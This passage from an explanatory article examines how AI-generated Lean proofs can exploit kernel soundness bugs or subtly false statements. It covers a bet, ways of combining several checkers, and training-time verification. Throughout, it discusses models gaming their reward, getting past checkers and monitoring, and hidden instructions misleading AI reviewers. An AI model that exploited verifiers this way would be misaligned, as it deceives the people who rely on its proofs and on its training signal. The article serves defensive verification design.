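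Kumar's disproof exploited the kernel, and he produced it with AI assistance, but it was a published project, not an attempt in a training run. It is unclear how much he asked the model to look for bugs. De Moura, who repaired the fault, concluded from the case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and that this would keep happening (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). His comment is informed testimony about what models can do, but he did not say that any model had done this for reward during training.

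One of the two practitioners who made a public bet on Lean in September wondered whether OpenAI had deliberately searched for all the bugs it reported, or whether some had turned up when a model gamed its reward. Lean's release notes suggest a deliberate search, since the developers attribute all three discoveries to "AI adversarial testing". They also report that an OpenAI agent went on to build two different exploits from one of the bugs, which sounds like a continued investigation. But this is the Lean developers' account of OpenAI's work, and it doesn't explain how the models first came across the bugs.

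The lack of a documented case is weak evidence, for much the same reason as Lean 3's clean record. Companies rarely publish the proofs from their training runs, and a false proof that passed every check would look like a success. A company could look for such proofs by saving the export file of each accepted proof from its model and rechecking it with every new version of the kernel. If a proof that had earned a reward now failed, the company could investigate whether the model had exploited a bug or the new version was stricter.

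Developers could also mix false statements into the training problems and see whether the model "proves" any. Rute recalled that competitions for automated theorem provers begin with a soundness test of this kind. He thought it would work less well for language models, which might not attempt an obviously false statement but might attempt a subtly false one. So the false statements would have to look like the rest of the training set.

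### A bet on the next false proof

In the September bet, two formal methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, staked $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof would fool experts within a year. Max has about eight years' experience in the field and also works in computer security. Thomas writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

Max wins if all of the following happen:

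1. Within a year of the announcement, someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that claims a significant result.
2. The proof passes Comparator.
3. At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it.
4. The proof turns out to be flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a fault in Lean, and it takes at least 48 hours to discover this.

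They agree that models will cheat, and Thomas expects more soundness bugs and stronger models that find and exploit them. The dispute is over what happens once people start to examine a suspicious proof.

Max expects AI companies to train heavily on theorem proving for financial reasons, because it is the best available task that a computer can grade. Reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and he thinks it naive to expect Lean to be an exception. He also doubts that people will catch every fault, citing his security work, where attacks have exploited even the physics of memory chips. People struggle to read deliberately confusing code, and hidden instructions can mislead the language models that might help them.

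Thomas thinks an exploit is brittle and that investigators can examine it in many ways. His example is the Collatz disproof. If someone writes out its bad declaration as ordinary source code, Lean's elaborator rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Inspecting the declaration in the editor also produces an error. A simple program could write out every declaration in a suspicious proof as source code and list the ones that fail. Investigators can also load the export file into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it there.

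He also argues that code which interferes with Lean has to call certain unusual functions that experienced users recognise. An author can move the suspicious code elsewhere but can't easily remove it. This argument is strongest against tricks that depend on metaprograms and weaker against a kernel fault that ordinary-looking declarations can trigger, although reviewers could still examine the exported terms.

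Thomas himself worries that an exploit could be spread over many places that each look harmless. People can audit a short proof by hand, but a language model can produce a hundred million lines. The later Riemann proof, at 17 million lines, was already far too long for anyone to read in 48 hours. Thomas also admits that he said little about false or misleading statements on the trusted side, which Comparator cannot detect. Max could therefore win without any fault in a kernel, because a subtly wrong statement counts in his favour.

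The Collatz disproof shows how much may depend on the 48-hour limit. About three days passed between its publication and Gopinathan's report of the kernel fault. Max considers the case relevant but doesn't think it affects the outcome of the bet, because anyone who reviewed the proof could see that it was cheating. In a closer case, the parties to the bet would have to agree on when expert attention began, and on whether a strong suspicion counts as discovery or only an identified flaw does.

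Both would see a win for Max as a sign of serious misalignment and an urgent need to harden Lean. They worry that a model trained to get past both the kernel and a company's monitoring could also deceive many people. A win for Thomas would be harder to interpret. It could mean that investigators had exposed every false proof within two days, that nobody had posted a suitable one, or that a false proof had passed unnoticed.

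## How to combine the verdicts of several checkers

A laboratory that runs several checkers needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one decision. It could accept a proof only if every checker accepts it, follow the majority, or act on one fast checker's verdict and run the others later.

### Comparing the three rules

Suppose that three checkers each judge 1,000 false proofs, built to exploit different faults, and 100,000 valid ones. The numbers are invented, and each checker makes an equal share of the errors:

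| Checkers that give the wrong verdict | False proofs | Valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 914 | 98,340 |
| One | 75 | 1,500 |
| Two | 9 | 150 |
| All three | 2 | 10 |

Any one checker accepts 33 of the false proofs: 25 that fool it alone, 6 that also fool one of the others, and 2 that fool all three. The same sum for the valid proofs gives 500 + 100 + 10, or 610 false rejections. The rules then compare as follows:

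| Rule | False proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 33 | 610 |
| Majority of three | 11 | 160 |
| Unanimity | 2 | 1,660 |
| One fast checker, then all three | 33 at first, 2 in the end | 610 at first, 1,660 in the end |

A majority vote accepts fewer false proofs and rejects fewer valid ones than a single checker, so it is a sensible rule if mistakes are accidental. It is much weaker against an attacker, who needs only one of the 11 false proofs it accepts and can reuse it. Requiring unanimity reduces the 11 to two but wrongly rejects about ten times as many valid proofs as a majority vote.

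The checkers that form a majority can also be related and share a fault. In July 2026, two of Lean's three established checkers, the official kernel and its port Lean4Lean, had the Collatz fault. A proof that exploited only that fault could have been accepted by two votes to one, even if the third checker, nanoda, had been fully repaired and rejected it. Requiring all three to accept would have blocked the proof.

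Running the slower checkers later works for a published theorem, because people can withdraw the claim, but it works badly for training. In the example, 31 false proofs would earn a reward, and the model would learn from them before those checkers rejected them.

In the November results from Breitner's arena, each of the same three checkers rejects all 97 invalid proofs, so on this evidence a second or third vote adds no protection. Requiring unanimity would exclude nine of the 150 valid files, because Lean4Lean rejects seven and nanoda declines two others. A majority vote would accept all 150. Many of these files are deliberately awkward, so unanimity would probably exclude far fewer than 6 per cent of ordinary valid proofs.

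A decline should be treated separately from a rejection. Lean Kernel Arena's interface has separate exit codes for a rejection ("this proof is invalid") and a decline ("this checker can't process the file"). Its *Checker "evmlean"* describes a kernel in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, that reports running out of resources as a decline. If every checker must accept a proof, a decline should hold the proof back until another suitable checker has judged it, but it is no reason to suspect an exploit.

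A checker can achieve a low false acceptance rate simply by rejecting every proof. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-reject"* records a dummy program that rejected all 42 invalid proofs in an earlier test set, along with all 94 valid ones. A panel that accepts a proof only when every checker does would accept nothing if it included such a program.

### What each checker costs

The following table gives the arena's November measurements for exports of Lean's most basic library file, its core library, and all of Mathlib. The Mathlib export is 112 million lines long, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. The fastest entry is nano-lean, a checker written in Rust.

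| Checker | Basic file (3.6 MB) | Core library (332 MB) | Mathlib (5.9 GB) | Memory for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 0.38 s | 67 s | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| nanoda | about 0.15 s | about 37 s | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| Lean4Lean | 0.43 s | 95 s | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| nano-lean | about 0.03 s | about 4 s | 63 s | 5.0 GB |

The arena calculates these times by counting instructions and assuming six billion a second, so they measure processor work, not waiting time. A user may wait less for nanoda, which spreads its work over four threads. Running all three established checkers on Mathlib takes 90 minutes of processor time, but only about 40 minutes of waiting if they run in parallel on separate cores. Running nano-lean alongside the official kernel increases the work by 3 per cent.

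The kernel itself checks small proofs quickly. The official kernel takes about 32 milliseconds on the smallest test files, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, and most of that must be start-up. Comparator's median time on AXLE's traffic, by comparison, was 95.7 seconds. Compiling and exporting therefore probably take up much of the time in a careful check, and a second checker can read the same export file.

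### Why the fastest checker should not decide alone

Nano-lean rejects every invalid proof in the arena and accepts every valid one. Its speed is not evidence of soundness, because the speed ranking uses Mathlib, which is valid. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"* shows that another fast checker, written in a restricted form of Python, checks Mathlib in 96 seconds but wrongly accepts four invalid proofs.

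Fast checkers save time by storing earlier results and skipping comparisons, and each shortcut relies on some assumption. For example, when sonanoda, the experimental copy of nanoda, compares `f a h b` with `f a' h' b'`, where h and h' are proofs, it compares a with a' and b with b' but skips the types of h and h'. Those types must match if both expressions are well-typed. But if a fault elsewhere has let in an ill-typed expression, the skipped comparison might have exposed it. Lean Kernel Arena describes sonanoda as "not intended for production use".

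Nano-lean is also more permissive than the official kernel. Both finish 28 of the arena's 30 corner cases. They disagree on 11, and each time nano-lean accepts a file that the official kernel rejects. Nobody knows of a contradiction that follows from these cases, but nano-lean's rules go beyond the official ones here, and somebody would need to show that the extra equalities are safe.

This permissiveness does no harm when every checker must accept a proof, because the official kernel can still reject it. Nano-lean would make a good first filter or additional checker. Using it alone would save half an hour on Mathlib but lose the protection of the older programs.

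### The Navier–Stokes disagreement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem. Two say that smooth solutions always exist, and two say that they can break down.

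OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of both breakdown statements on 8 September. An internal AI system found the argument, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean. The accompanying repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. In unbounded space, the theorem rules out only solutions whose kinetic energy stays bounded. The repository also proves that a smooth solution of the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity, can break down without an external force.

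The arena's test `navier-stokes-euler` almost certainly comes from this repository, given its name. In the copy of 28 November, 27 of the 36 entries accept the file, eight decline it or run out of time, and only Lean4Lean rejects it. That rejection would make OpenAI's theorem fail under strict unanimity but would make no difference under a majority rule.

Lean Kernel Arena records that Lean4Lean stopped before finishing, after 76 seconds, on a file that takes the official kernel 11.2 minutes, but it doesn't record the reason. Neither of the two plausible explanations involves a mistake in the proof.

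One possibility is a version mismatch. Lean4Lean checks that Lean's most basic definitions are the ones it expects, so its verdict can depend on which release of Lean produced the file. Breitner reported in February that Lean4Lean had begun to have problems after he moved some tests to a newer version. OpenAI built its project with a release candidate of Lean 4.34.0, whereas the Mathlib export that Lean4Lean accepts comes from 4.36.0.

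The other possibility is that Lean4Lean reached an internal limit, such as Carneiro's cap of 1,000 nested calls. Its other false rejections support this. Five of the remaining six are speed tests, and some of those have an invalid twin:

| Speed test | Lean4Lean, valid file | Lean4Lean, invalid twin | Official kernel, valid file | Official kernel, invalid twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `proj-applied-struct` | rejects, 782 ms | rejects, 781 ms | accepts, 14.0 s | rejects, 4.9 s |
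| `unfold-before-literal` | rejects, 775 ms | rejects, 775 ms | accepts, 14.5 s | rejects, 4.9 s |

Lean4Lean takes almost exactly the same time on both members of each pair, so it seems to stop at the same point in both, before it reaches the difference between them. A mismatch in the basic definitions should show up much sooner in files this small, so a limit is the better explanation for the speed tests, and it may well explain the Navier–Stokes file too. The error message would probably show which explanation is right.

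If this is right, some of Lean4Lean's correct answers are also less impressive than they look, because it rejects those invalid twins for a reason that is probably unrelated to their faults.

If somebody raised the limit and Lean4Lean then accepted the file, every checker able to finish it would agree. That would be strong evidence that the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms, but weaker than 28 separate confirmations. Going by names and known ancestry, the 27 entries that already accept the file come from at most 15 projects. Six of the 27 entries also accept at least one proof in the arena that is known to be invalid. Excluding those six leaves 21 entries from at most 11 projects. Lean4Lean would add little independence because it is a port of the official kernel.

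Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but agreement among checkers doesn't establish that the formal statement expresses the Clay problem. OpenAI did well to take its statement almost unchanged from the *Formal Conjectures* collection. The relevant page, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, defines the equations for any number of dimensions, so a reader should confirm that the proved theorem concerns three. The theorem also includes an external force, which the Clay statement permits, so it doesn't show that a viscous fluid can break down without one.

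### Which checks to run during training

A laboratory can't run every checker on every attempt, and doesn't need to. Most failed attempts never compile. A reasonable arrangement would have four stages:

1. On every attempt, software compiles the file in a sandbox, compares the theorem with a trusted statement and checks the axioms.
2. On every attempt that passes, two unrelated checkers read the export file before the model gets any reward.
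3. On a sample of rewarded attempts, slower or less convenient checkers repeat the work.
4. On every result that the laboratory intends to publish, all suitable checkers run, and a person reads the statement.

If money is short, the second stage should take priority over sampling, which may catch an exploit only after the model has learned to produce it reliably. If a slow checker examines 1 per cent of rewarded attempts, a false proof has to appear about 300 times before the chance of catching it reaches 95 per cent. If it examines 10 per cent, the false proof has to appear 29 times. Sampling is still worthwhile for finding faults that both regular checkers share.

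When the checkers disagree, the laboratory should withhold the reward, because a false rejection loses one useful example, while a false acceptance teaches the model a trick that it can apply to other problems. The laboratory can leave the attempt out of the update until somebody knows which checker was wrong, instead of giving it a score of zero. In training schemes that compare each attempt with its group's average, a zero discourages whatever the model did. If the proof was valid, the model would learn to avoid a sound method, perhaps one that needs a lot of computation.

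The system should report disagreements between checkers to a person, because they usually mean that at least one checker has a bug or has hit a limit. The exceptions are corner cases where either verdict is acceptable. In the invented example, the checkers disagree on 1,734 proofs, of which only 84 are false, so nobody could examine each one from scratch. Software could rerun the timeouts with a higher limit and group the rest by error message. A sudden rise in one group would need immediate attention, because the model might have found a fault in one checker and be closer to getting false proofs past the others.

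### Choosing the panel

Littlewood and Miller's formula favours combining checkers that tend to fail on different inputs. The official kernel and nanoda are the natural pair to start with because they have different authors, languages, runtimes and number libraries. Lean4Lean has the advantage of a partial proof of correctness, but it adds little variety.

Kiota, which its author wrote from scratch, might make a better third member. It accepts none of the arena's invalid proofs but declines two of them. According to Lean Kernel Arena, it also declined the Navier–Stokes file after more than seven minutes. Eink0rn is written in Haskell, so it would add another language and runtime. It gives no wrong verdicts but declines four valid files.

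Who wrote a checker matters, even when the author is a program. According to Lean Kernel Arena, an AI agent working in Claude Code wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, which accepts two invalid proofs. One failure is weak evidence about AI-written checkers in general. But if one model writes a checker and a model from the same family later trains against it, the checker and the trained model may share blind spots, so a laboratory should pair such a checker with one of different origin.

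The laboratory should also review the panel regularly. It can turn each new fault into a test, and any checker that fails the test should lose its vote until its developers fix it.

### Rechecking after a repair

A verdict depends on the checker's version, so for each accepted proof a laboratory should keep the export file, the trusted statement, the list of permitted axioms, and the name and version of every checker that ran. When developers fix a soundness bug, the laboratory can then run the new version on the old files without recompiling the model's code.

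This is practical for small proofs. If a million export files average 3.6 megabytes, the size of the one for Lean's basic library file, they take up 3.6 terabytes. Compression should reduce that to roughly a sixth, judging by the arena's downloadable test collection. At 0.38 seconds each, the official kernel could recheck them all in about 106 hours on one core, or about an hour on a hundred cores. Proofs that use much of Mathlib have far larger exports, but a laboratory could store the shared library once and, for each proof, only its own declarations.

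Some rejections on the second run will be false, for instance when the Lean4Lean build doesn't match the file's release of Lean. If a rewarded proof turns out to be an exploit, the model has already learned from it, so removing the proof from the records isn't enough. The laboratory can find when the exploit first earned a reward and resume training from a copy of the model saved before then.

Published evidence can also disappear. uda-lab, which maintains a Lean project called leray-hopf, notes that the logs and files behind its verification badge expire, though the badge itself doesn't. uda-lab therefore stores durable copies of them with its releases.

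### What developers and laboratories do now

Lean's developers recommend a procedure for people who must guard against malicious proofs. After the false Collatz disproof, The Lean Language Reference advised those users to update nanoda as well as Lean. The developers also promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

Rute suggested in May 2025 that especially cautious users could run several external checkers. By December he was also asking for target theorems in a form that Comparator can use, with no imports from outside Mathlib. According to Rute, this would give people "a clear target". Readers would also have less unfamiliar code to inspect before trusting the statement.

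OpenAI's Navier–Stokes repository includes instructions for checking the results with Comparator. The lean-eval benchmark's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* publishes the theorem statements and links to any public proofs, so outsiders can run their own checkers.

Much less is public about the checks used in training. OpenAI's announcement describes the verification of the finished Navier–Stokes proof but not the checks that decided its model's rewards. Axiom Math's fast check and DeepSeek's apparent reliance on Lean's messages suggest that a laboratory may use weaker checks in training than on the proofs it publishes.
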